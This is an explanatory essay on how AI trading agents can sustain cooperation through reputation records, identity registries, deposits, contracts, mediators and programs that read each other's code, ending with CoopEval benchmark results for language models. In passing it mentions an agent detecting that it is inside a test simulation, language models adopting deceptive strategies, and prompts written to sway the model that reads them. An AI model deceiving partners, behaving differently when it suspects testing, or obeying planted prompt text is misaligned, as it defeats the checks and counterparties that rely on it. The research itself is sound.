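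Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, proved that records can support full cooperation even if they contain only an agent's own actions and what its immediate partners did to it. The result applies when agents stay in the market for a long time and records have few errors. If a purchasing agent refuses to cooperate with a cheating supplier, the log shows that the supplier also withheld cooperation, so the refusal doesn't harm the purchasing agent's standing. The paper classifies eBay's ratings as first-order and Airbnb's as second-order, because Airbnb users can also look up how their partners' earlier partners behaved. Software that handles both sides of a deal could log this extra information with almost no extra work.

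### Records that agents can edit

A log is little use if agents can remove the bad entries. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied a market in which an agent decides after each deal whether future partners will see the result. Agents that stay in such a market long enough almost never cooperate. An agent can always keep its present standing by deleting the latest entry, so its prospects never get worse. Once its standing is as high as it can go, it gains nothing more from honesty. A small cost for each deletion, such as a bribe to an unhappy customer, doesn't change this finding.

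Real ratings have related problems. Pei cites research in which only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied. Fear of retaliation was one reason dissatisfied buyers stayed silent. According to research that Wolitzky reviews, eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 tended to rate buyers just after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay moved to a system that rates only sellers, so sellers could no longer retaliate with bad ratings. A marketplace for AI agents could instead hold back both sides' reports until each had submitted one. This would prevent retaliation within a single deal, but a supplier could still file a false report against a customer that had left it for a rival.

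### The price of a new name

An agent that can't delete a bad record may still be able to escape it by returning under a new name. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed communities in which anyone can do this. No agent in such a community can be worse off than a newcomer for long, because it could become one. A bad record is therefore a punishment only if newcomers are worse off than established members.

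Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues". In one arrangement, they always cooperate, while established agents sometimes defect on them. With the jar payoffs and an 80% chance that an agent trades again after each round, starting over has to lower the agent's payoff by at least 1.25 to deter cheating, as in a market without records. If established agents defect on newcomers with probability *q*, a newcomer earns 2 − 3*q* in its first round instead of 2. The loss reaches 1.25 when *q* is about 0.42, so established agents have to defect on newcomers in about two deals out of five.

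This is another form of the trust-building phase. Honest newcomers suffer in both because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The dues waste less than the trust-building phase does, however, because when a newcomer loses out, the established agent keeps what it would have given up to help.

Records have a larger advantage when partnerships end by chance, because an honest agent keeps its reputation and usually doesn't have to repeat the trial with its next partner, as it would without a record. Suppose partnerships last five rounds on average and agents stay in the market for 100. Agents keep 80% of the full gain from cooperation if every partnership starts with one trial round, and about 98% if only partnerships that include a newcomer need one. A trustworthy public record can therefore replace much of what agents gain by staying with one partner, as long as they keep the same name.

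Friedman and Resnick showed that if honest agents sometimes make mistakes, easily replaced names limit what the community can earn, even with dues and however much its members value the future. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the problem, lists payments for identifiers as one remedy. In the example above, a fee of 1.25 for each new name would deter cheating without mistreating newcomers. But honest newcomers would also have to pay it, and some might not be able to.

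Former partners can also vouch for an agent. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, agents that have reached the cooperative stage of a partnership can write letters for each other. Nobody can verify the contents, but the letters still make agents better off by shortening the trust-building phase of new partnerships. An agent can get a letter only by staying with a partner long enough to begin cooperating, which a hit-and-run agent doesn't do. With AI agents, however, an operator could get around this requirement by running a second agent just to write references for the first.

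### What the name refers to

Every result so far assumes that a name belongs to one agent whose character stays fairly constant, which is usually true of human traders. An AI agent's record could refer to its trading account, the underlying model, its instructions, or the person or company that runs it (the operator).

| Record attached to | Useful for judging | How a cheat could escape it |
|---|---|---|
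| Account | How whatever ran under that name behaved | Open another account |
| Model | How the same system behaved for many users | Switch models |
| Instructions | What the owner told the agent to do | Rewrite a sentence |
| Operator | Who profits from cheating | Set up another company |

A record attached only to the model would be unfair as well as easy to escape. If a thousand firms use one model and a few instruct it to cheat, the honest firms share the blame. A record attached only to the instructions would ignore the model's effect on behaviour, since the same instructions can produce different behaviour in different models.

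Suppose the jam maker's supplier has made 500 honest deliveries and then replaces the model behind its agent but keeps the account name. The record was useful to buyers as evidence of how the agent would behave and as something the supplier could lose. The evidence is now out of date, but the supplier still has a reputation to protect. That gives it a reason to check that the new model won't cheat, unless it plans to close next week. In that case, it might sell the account to somebody who wants to exploit it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to trade their records.

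The supplier could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the date of each change to its model or instructions. Buyers could then be slightly more cautious until they had seen how the new version behaved. Treating the updated supplier as a complete newcomer would be excessive, because operators would delay security fixes to avoid having to earn trust from scratch.

If fifty copies of an agent trade under one name, a single copy that cheats puts the business of all fifty at risk, which gives their operator a strong reason to control them. But their errors also add up under that name. If each copy makes one deal per round and fails in one deal in 1,000, the fifty together record about five failures every 100 rounds. A single agent that fails in one deal in 100 records only about one, although it fails ten times as often per deal. Partners therefore need to see the failure rate as well as the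 number of failures.

An operator could also add copies just before it cheats. With a one-round trial and an 80% chance of trading again, an agent that starts afresh loses 1.6 in cooperation, so cheating one partner for a gain of 1 isn't worthwhile. But two copies that cheat two partners at the same moment gain 2. If the operator started the second copy only to cheat, that copy has no regular business to lose, so the total loss is still 1.6. To prevent this, a marketplace would have to limit how many deals one record could support at a time.

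When one operator has many names, cheating under one of them need not affect the others. The operator can also prepare replacements with apparently good histories for when one of its names gets a bad record. Two of its own agents could go through the trial together and praise each other afterwards, and the operator would lose almost nothing because it is on both sides. Dues deter this only if newcomers have to pay them to independent partners. Linking every name to its operator is more effective, since cheating under one name would then damage them all, and the operator would have to pay to set up a new company to get a clean record.

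### Registries and who answers for an agent

Such links require some way to identify agents. In a 2024 paper on IDs for AI systems, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information about the system attached. A partner could then tell one copy from another. A 2025 paper by Chan and others, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also discusses ways to tie an agent to a person or company.

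Hadfield and Koh compare two ways to decide who is accountable. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or firm that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. That rule would fit poorly with existing law, which seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. Alternatively, the law could treat an agent somewhat like a corporation, which others can sue in its own name. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize, because otherwise a judgment against it would have no more effect than a bad rating on an account it was about to abandon.

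IAB Tech Lab's registry of advertising agents, which was operating in 2026, is closer to the first approach. Its identity checks help establish who is behind an agent, but not whether the agent keeps its promises. The trust statuses that sellers assign to buyers' agents are closer to a record of conduct, but each seller keeps its own register.

If a shared record of conduct showed both sides of every deal, a rival could learn who supplied the jam maker and how often it ordered. Separating accountability from public identity may be part of the answer. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each person could obtain exactly one online persona without giving a real name. Attendance proves nothing about a program that can be copied, so the persona would have to belong to the program's operator. A marketplace could then show partners the operator's standing while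 hiding its name. If the marketplace also kept a private list matching personas to names, the operator would have to trust it not to leak the list.

### When honest deals fail

Strict records can also exclude agents that have done nothing wrong. If errors put a false mark on an honest agent in 1% of its deals, it has less than a 1% chance of a clean record after 500 deals. Software might make that many deals in an afternoon, while a person might take years. Clark and colleagues note that under their counting rule, nearly every agent that stays in the market long enough will end up in bad standing, for any fixed limit on marks.

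Old entries could expire, unlike the deletions in Pei's model, where the agent chooses which entries disappear. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should put an agent on a permanent blacklist, and note that erasing records could also keep business from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. But an agent can plan to cheat again when the record of its last offence is about to expire.

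Even a forgiving public record works less well than a lasting partnership when deals fail. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, modelled agents that meet a new partner every round and see how that partner's past deals turned out. A deal can fail even when both sides cooperate, and it always fails if either defects, so agents can't tell from a failure who was at fault. Under the best rule they found, an agent loses its good standing after only some of its failed deals, selected by a public random draw.

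The table applies their formula to the jar payoffs, with *b* = 3, and adds the equivalent calculation for two agents that can deal only with each other. In both cases the agents expect to keep trading for a long time.

| Honest deals that fail | Most of the full gain that agents can keep with changing partners | Most that a fixed pair can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% |
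| 10% | 69% | 94% |
| 15% | 0% | 91% |

A failure in a fixed pair harms only that pair, but in a community, an agent that has lost its standing goes on to have failed deals with new partners, some of whom lose their standing too. The figures for the community cover only equilibria in which partners never settle for mutual defection when both could do better by cooperating. They also depend on nobody being able to tell who caused a failure, so reliable logs of each side's actions could narrow the gap between the community and the fixed pair.

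The gap is small when cheating is not very tempting. If *b* were 11, an agent would gain from cheating only a tenth of what mutual cooperation was worth. With 10% of honest deals failing, agents that changed partners could keep about 98% of the full gain, and a fixed pair could keep about 99%. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is relatively better suited to low-stakes dealings. By that reasoning, the jam maker would do better to change suppliers freely for plain jars but keep one supplier for a design that takes a month of shared work.

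## Which commitment devices can hold agents to an agreement?

A *commitment device* is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or penalizes it. A supplier that plans to close next week has no reason to worry about a bad record, but it may still keep its word if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, or if it has handed the decision to somebody else. With a good device, two agents that have never met and expect never to meet again could cooperate without loyalty.

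Suppose two strangers agree on a single order of jars, with the usual promises of an honest forecast and reserved stock. As before, each gets 2 if both keep their promises, and an agent that cheats an honest partner saves the cost of 1 and gets 3. A commitment device has to outweigh that extra 1.

### Deposits and hostages

The two agents could each leave a deposit with an escrow service, a third party that holds money until a deal is complete. They would agree beforehand on what counts as a breach. The service would check the forecast against the jam maker's production plan and the reservation against the supplier's warehouse records. It would keep the deposit of any agent that cheated and return the others.

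If the service catches every breach, any deposit above 1 is enough. With a deposit of 1.5, cheating an honest partner brings 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. If the service catches a breach only with probability *p*, a cheat loses *p* times the deposit on average, so the deposit must exceed 1/*p*. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does, because cheating always saves 1 but loses more than 1 on average.

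If the service catches half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed 2. If it catches one in twenty, the deposit must exceed 20, which is ten times what an honest agent earns from the order. Wrongly penalising honest agents also raises the required deposit. If the service catches 80% of breaches but penalises 5% of honest agents, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by only 75 percentage points, so the deposit must exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

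The deposit doesn't have to be money. In a 1983 article, the economist Oliver Williamson explained how firms support trade with *hostages*, things of value that one side will lose if it backs out. In his main case, a producer can serve a buyer more cheaply by investing in specialised equipment, but the investment is wasted if the buyer cancels. A buyer that has posted a hostage worth as much as the equipment will take that loss into account before cancelling. Its willingness to post one also helps the producer tell serious buyers from the rest.

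Whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. If the supplier would receive the jam maker's deposit after a breach, it has a reason to provoke a breach or falsely claim one. Williamson proposed choosing a hostage that matters to the giver but not to the holder. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the less beautiful one, because her captor is less likely to want to keep her. An escrow service could remove the same temptation by destroying forfeited deposits, but the victim of a real breach would then receive no compensation.

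Some traditional hostages would not work between AI agents. If the jam maker handed over a secret recipe as security, the supplier could return the file and keep a copy. A permit to trade on a marketplace would be a better hostage, because the marketplace could cancel it but the supplier would have no use for it.

### Contracts with side payments

Two agents can also agree that a cheat will pay its victim. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts that leave agents free to act as they like but transfer rewards between them according to what they do. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. The same contract changes the jar payoffs as follows:

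| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 is enough to ensure this. If a court or marketplace detects a breach only with probability *p*, the payment must be above 1/*p*. The contract takes effect only if both agents accept it. They have good reason to, because without it they would both defect and get nothing.

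Payments make possible some agreements that promises alone do not. Christoffersen and colleagues tested their contracts in a game called Cleanup, in which agents earn rewards by eating apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so an agent would gain nothing by signing a contract like those of Hughes and colleagues, which only bound agents to particular actions. But it might well agree to clean if it were paid for each piece of waste it removed. In groups of two, four and eight, learning agents with such contracts earned far more in total than agents that learned separately.

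They also earned more than agents that could only give each other gifts. An agent has no selfish reason to reward a partner that has already helped. The partner can foresee this, so a payment has to be binding before the partner acts.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if one agent proposes the contract and can choose from a wide enough range, the agents achieve the highest possible total payoff in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. But the proposer can keep all the gain. In the jar example, it could demand a signing fee of 2 from its partner. The proposer would end with 4 and the partner with 0, which is what the partner would get by refusing. If two or more agents can make proposals, they are no longer guaranteed to reach the highest total.

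Easy switching helps the partner here. A purchasing agent that can get 2 from another supplier won't accept a contract that leaves it with nothing, so a proposer facing competition has to share the gain.

Requiring both sides to accept the contract matters. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let each player make binding promises of payment on its own. They found that this doesn't always lead to the best total outcome, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and promises cost nothing to make.

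Such promises can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that cheating an honest partner is worth 4 instead of 3. The purchasing agent announces that it will pay the supplier 1.1 if the supplier cooperates while the purchasing agent defects, and 10 if the purchasing agent itself cooperates. The second promise makes the purchasing agent certain to defect, unless the supplier has offered it an even larger reward for cooperating. The supplier can then get 0.1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. The purchasing agent keeps 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, more than the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

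The supplier can use the same trick. Neither will settle for mutual cooperation unless it gets about 2.9, but mutual cooperation is worth only 4 to the two of them in total. With the original jar payoffs, the trick would bring 1.9 and wouldn't be worthwhile, so the danger depends on how tempting it is to cheat. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a reply to Jackson and Wilkie's paper, letting two players make binding offers in turn supports certain efficient outcomes better than having them make offers at the same time.

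### Letting a mediator act

A *mediator* is a third party that follows a published rule to act for the agents that delegate their choices to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, who developed the theory in a 2009 paper, assumed that a mediator can neither force agents to delegate nor punish those that don't. A simple rule still solves the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of the delegating agent if only one does.

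The purchasing agent can delegate, cooperate on its own or defect on its own, and so can the supplier's agent. The purchasing agent's payoffs are:

| Purchasing agent | Supplier's agent delegates | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegates** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Cooperates** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Defects** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and when the other agent delegates, it is the only choice that gives a payoff of 2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to delegate. Neither has to put down a deposit, and nobody has to check for breaches afterwards, because the mediator makes both moves.

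However, the mediator must be able to carry out those moves. A marketplace could hold the jam maker's forecast and release it at the same moment as it reserves jars in the supplier's stock system. But it could not stop a warehouse worker from selling those jars to somebody else the next day. For that part of the promise, the agents would also need a deposit or a contract.

Monderer and Tennenholtz focused on agreements that no group of agents could profit from breaking together. Mediators make such agreements possible in more games, but not in the majority game. Any two of the three jam makers can still collect the whole rebate, whatever a mediator does for the third, so only something like an exit penalty will hold them to an equal split.

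### Programs that read each other

An AI agent can also let its partner read its code. In a *program game*, each owner submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither owner would gain by replacing their own.

The earliest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Several researchers discovered it independently from the 1980s onwards. If both owners submit this program, both get 2. If only one does, the other owner faces a defector and gets at most 0. This works in a single meeting between strangers, without a deposit or record.

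But the exact-copy test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a harmless change, such as an added comment, makes such programs defect on each other. Even an extra space would do it, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld noted in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. He added that one owner might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". These rules mean the same thing, but the two programs would not cooperate. The jam maker and its supplier would have to agree on every character in advance, and a security update to either program could end their cooperation.

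A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to keep it up to date. Searching an opponent's code for signs that it will cooperate is worse. Oesterheld recalled a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winner contained those words but defected.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

In later designs, a program decides whether to cooperate based on what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

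When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and it is not obvious that either can. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It applies to any statement for which one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true". According to the theorem, one can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

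1. If a proof of the statement exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot then cooperates, which makes the statement true.
3. The first two steps follow from the programs' code, so one can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the statement exists.
5. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Two FairBots can do this even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. A defector can't exploit either of them as long as their logic proves only true statements, an assumption that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states in its derivation. A real program can't search forever, but the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a large enough length.

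FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because defecting on such a program would earn a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Their improved design, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect on a program that always defects. An unconditionally loyal agent would fail this test and PrudentBot would exploit it, so loyalty is safer with conditions when agents can read each other's code.

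The main practical difficulty is that proofs require code that can be analysed. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. That would rule out the method for most current AI agents, at least for the parts of their decisions that a language model makes.

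### Cooperating on the strength of a simulation

An agent could instead run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that did only this would never finish, because each simulation would start another. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

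When two of these programs meet, one of the simulated programs eventually cooperates without checking what its opponent does. Every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both real programs cooperate. With ε at 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average.

If ε is too high, a program does better by always defecting. It gets 3 whenever its opponent cooperates without looking, for an average of 3ε, while a program that cooperates gets 2. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3. For any *b*, the condition is 1 − ε ≥ 1/*b*, which is the condition for cooperation between two agents that can deal only with each other, with 1 − ε in place of δ. In effect, the programs play a repeated game in simulation before they play once for real, and the threat of retaliation in the simulated rounds replaces the threat of losing future business.

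These designs don't require owners to agree on one program text or even one method. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, provided PrudentBot tolerates the small chance that the simulating program will cooperate with a program that always defects. The exact-copy program still defects against all three.

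Simulation is harder in groups of three or more. If a program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. A program that simulates only one opponent avoids this growth but may punish the wrong agent, because the opponent it saw defecting may have been punishing a third. Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which makes them stop at the same depth and lets them see the whole simulated history. They proved that without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every outcome that exact-copy programs can.

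### When an agreement costs something to arrange

Agents may have to draft a contract, lock up a deposit or run thousands of simulations to make an agreement. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled how costly agreements spread in a population. In their model, some agents pay to propose a commitment before a single prisoner's dilemma, and a partner that accepts and then defects has to pay compensation. The researchers found that cooperation could become common if the cost of proposing stayed within certain limits, and that it reached higher levels than when agents punished defectors without a prior agreement.

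Agents that accept proposals but never make them can still take advantage of those that do make them. Suppose arranging a commitment to the jar deal costs 0.5, and two proposers who meet split the cost, so each gets 1.75. An agent that only accepts gets 2 when it meets a proposer, leaving the proposer with 1.5, but gets nothing when it meets another agent that only accepts. If strategies that earn more become more common, the population settles at about six proposers for every agent that only accepts.

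Han and colleagues found that cooperation rose further when proposers insisted on sharing the cost. In the example, an agent that only accepts would then get 1.75 from a proposer and nothing from another agent like itself, so it would always do worse than a proposer. An online marketplace could easily do this by charging both sides the same fee.

### What a replaceable agent can still do

An AI agent might evade a commitment by abandoning its name, changing its program after a partner has inspected it, or cheating where nobody can check.

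| Device | If the agent abandons its name | If its owner swaps the program | If nobody can verify the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | It loses the deposit | The deposit still covers its conduct | Fails |
| Contract with payments | It may never pay | The contract still covers its conduct | Fails |
| Mediator | Makes no difference to moves the mediator has made | Makes no difference to those moves | Works only for moves the mediator makes |
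| Programs that read each other | Makes no difference | Fails, unless somebody checks which program is running | Works only for acts the program controls |

A deposit deters an agent that plans to disappear, since the agent has already handed over the money. But the escrow service must hold the deposit until it has finished checking the goods. If it returns deposits on delivery but hidden cracks take a month to appear, the supplier's agent has three weeks or more to disappear.

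An agent that breaks a contract owes money it may not have, so the contract needs either a deposit or an identified operator that a court can force to pay.

A program that reads its partner's code, such as FairBot, can cooperate with a stranger because it relies on the stranger's code rather than its name. But the theory assumes that the program each owner publishes is the one that actually plays. A supplier could publish FairBot and run something else. The marketplace could prevent this by collecting both programs and running them itself. Alternatively, the computer that runs an agent could contain a chip that signs a statement identifying the running program, a technique called *remote attestation*. Partners would then have to trust the marketplace or the chip's manufacturer.

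A simulation is useful as a test only if the agent cannot recognise it. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a program cannot tell whether it is a simulation, but a language-model agent might work this out by noticing that its bank balance never changes.

Cheating that nobody can verify is the most serious problem for every device. If the purchasing agent inflates its forecast slightly and the jam maker's plans are private, the escrow service has nothing to compare the forecast with. As *p* approaches zero, the necessary deposit grows without limit. A long relationship works better in this case, because a supplier that suspects its customer can leave or stop reserving extra stock without proving anything.

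### Binding one order or the whole relationship

All four devices can hold strangers to an agreement in a single exchange, which repeated dealings cannot do, so they can replace a trust-building phase. In partnerships that last five rounds on average, adequate deposits would let agents earn 2 a round instead of the 1.6 that a one-round trial allows, minus the cost of locking up the money and checking for breaches.

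An agent bound in this way can keep every promise and still leave the next week. This does no harm when the jam maker is buying plain jars, because the next supplier will post a deposit too, but it matters when one side has invested in the other. Suppose the supplier spends 5 on a mould for the jam maker's own design and recovers 1 a week. If the jam maker leaves after two weeks, the supplier is 3 short, even though every order went as agreed.

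The agents could bind the relationship with an exit fee that starts at 5 and falls by 1 a week. The fee would cover the supplier's loss at every stage and disappear once the supplier had recovered the cost of the mould. This is close to Williamson's hostage, which matched the value of the producer's equipment. The jam maker can no longer switch for free while the fee lasts, but it has accepted this deliberately and for a limited time.

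If an honest agent can withdraw its deposit whenever it leaves, the deposit binds only its conduct. If the agent forfeits the deposit by leaving early, the deposit also binds it to stay. Programs that read each other could in principle contain a rule about staying, but the rule would bind them only while neither owner can replace their program.

None of this covers problems that nobody foresaw, such as the supplier's broken furnace. People usually leave such matters to the relationship.

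### Commitments among language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of whether language-model agents can use these devices. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. Without any device, all the recent models defected almost every time.

In the contract and mediator conditions, each agent proposed a contract or a rule for a mediator. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes became available. They could still refuse to sign the winning contract or to delegate to the winning mediator. Both devices produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputation did.

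Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, between 80% and 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in a three-player public goods game and in a game where two sellers can undercut each other's prices. Contracts did especially well in the public goods game, where 94% of them made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agents did. Agents could vote for each other's proposals, so one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

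A commitment device that works for perfectly rational agents can still fail because of how real models play. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, did not consistently delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best option but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

The study's software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule without error. No agent could hide a breach, run out of money or return under another name. The study is good evidence that language models can draft and accept workable commitments, but not that those commitments would hold in a market with imperfect enforcement.

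Cooper and colleagues suggest that a prompt could serve as a program that a language model interprets. The jam maker and the supplier would then exchange their agents' instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied language models that wrote programs able to read one another in 2025, and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Prompts add another risk, because a supplier could include a sentence designed to influence the model that reads it.

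### Threats and races to commit

An agent can use commitment to threaten as well as to reassure. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure against hostile partners, and many such outcomes are unfair. Suppose the supplier submits a program that cooperates 40% of the time if the purchasing agent always cooperates, and never cooperates otherwise. The purchasing agent gets 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it accepts, and the supplier gets 2.6.

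The freedom to leave is a good defence against a threat to withhold cooperation. If another supplier offers equal terms worth 2, the threat has no force. The defence is weaker if most suppliers use copies of one agent, because they might all make the same demand.

If the first agent to commit gets the better terms, agents will want to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo warned in a 2019 essay on *commitment races* that agents may bind themselves before they have learned enough about each other, and that their commitments may then clash. If the purchasing agent and the supplier each commit to accepting no less than 2.6 from a deal worth 4, their demands total 5.2 and neither gets anything. Fast software could make this mistake before its owners knew that negotiations had started.

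An agent with many possible partners loses one deal if its demands clash with a partner's, because it can look for another partner. The danger is greater when two agents have no good substitute for each other. A marketplace could remove the advantage of announcing a demand first by recognising only commitments that both sides have signed, but it can't stop an owner from privately building an agent that refuses anything below 2.6.

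### Trusting the enforcer

Every commitment device relies on an enforcer. An escrow service holding 1,000 deposits of 2 each, for example, could steal 2,000 today. If it charges 0.02 per deal and handles 1,000 deals a week, it earns 20 a week and would need almost two years to earn that much. To be trusted, it has to value its future business highly or have owners whom a court can find. The agents' freedom to change names and partners therefore depends on the enforcer not having the same freedom.

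A *smart contract*, a program on a shared ledger that releases money automatically, can replace the escrow service and remove the temptation to steal. But someone still has to report whether the jars were cracked, and the supplier could bribe whoever does. Enforcers are easier to trust when neither side owns them and the facts they must check are simple, such as whether a payment arrived by noon.

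Even perfect enforcement does not guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that agents may all defect and reject every contract, because one agent gains nothing by accepting a contract that the other will refuse. It is also an equilibrium for two agents to both ignore a mediator. Agents should be able to escape these equilibria easily if they lose nothing by signing or delegating in case their partner does the same. But if each proposal lowers the proposer's payoff by 0.5, an agent that expects a refusal will not make one. A marketplace could avoid this by having the mediator act for both agents unless one opts out. Two agents that did nothing would then get a payoff of 2 each, and neither would gain by opting out.

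## Do language-model agents cooperate when their partners change?

Language-model agents cooperate much less when they must switch partners every round than when they keep the same one, even if they can see how each new partner has behaved. It is less clear how being free to leave a partner affects cooperation, because the experiments that allow it have no comparison group of agents that must stay.

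### Six models and four dilemmas

The fullest evidence on changing partners comes from *CoopEval*, the benchmark in which Tewolde and colleagues also tested contracts and mediators. They used six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B. They told each agent to maximise its own points. The prompts never named the games and labelled the actions with codes such as "A0", so that agents had to reason about the payoffs instead of recalling a textbook answer.

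The agents played four social dilemmas:

| Dilemma | How agents cooperate | Why defecting is tempting |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gives up 1 so that its partner gets 2 | An agent that gives nothing keeps the 1 |
| Public goods game (three players) | Each puts a point into a pool, which grows by half and goes to all three equally | A contributor gets back only half of its own point |
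| Traveller's dilemma | Two sellers both ask the highest price, 5 | A seller that undercuts its rival earns its own price plus 2, and the rival earns that price minus 2 |
| Trust game | An investor entrusts money to a business, which shares the returns | The business gets 20 if it keeps everything and 10 if it shares |

In one condition, agents kept the same partner, or the same two partners in the public goods game, and could see their last three rounds together. In two others, they got new partners at random every round and could see a record of each partner's last three rounds. In one of these, the record covered only the partner's own games, while in the other it also covered the games of the partner's earlier partners and of those partners' partners.

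The researchers told the agents that after each round there was an 80% chance of another, so δ was 0.8. With changing partners, δ is the chance that an agent plays again with somebody else. The researchers actually ran 15 rounds each time, but gave later rounds less weight to match the falling chance of reaching them. They repeated each combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all. Three repetitions are too few to learn much about any one pairing of models, so the averages across pairings are more reliable.

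The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The figures for single dilemmas are rescaled from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no device | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
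| Same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

When agents changed partners and had the simpler record, they got little more than half of what they got with a lasting partner. In the traveller's dilemma, records did not help.

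In the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, cooperating was worthwhile for an agent that expected its next partners to refuse to cooperate with a defector. An agent that defects on a cooperator gains 1, but the defection stays on its record for three rounds. If its partners refuse to cooperate during that time, it loses 1 in each of those rounds that takes place, or 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 on average. Many agents apparently did not expect this response, so defecting was their best reply.

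The result for the fuller record is puzzling, because in theory the record should help partners tell a cheat from an agent that was only punishing one. Most of the drop from 0.32 to 0.23 comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also tried other values of δ and other lengths of history. The fuller record did better than the simpler one in two of the five settings and worse in three. This is weak evidence that the extra information does harm, but it suggests that these models could not use it well. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that language models handle long histories badly.

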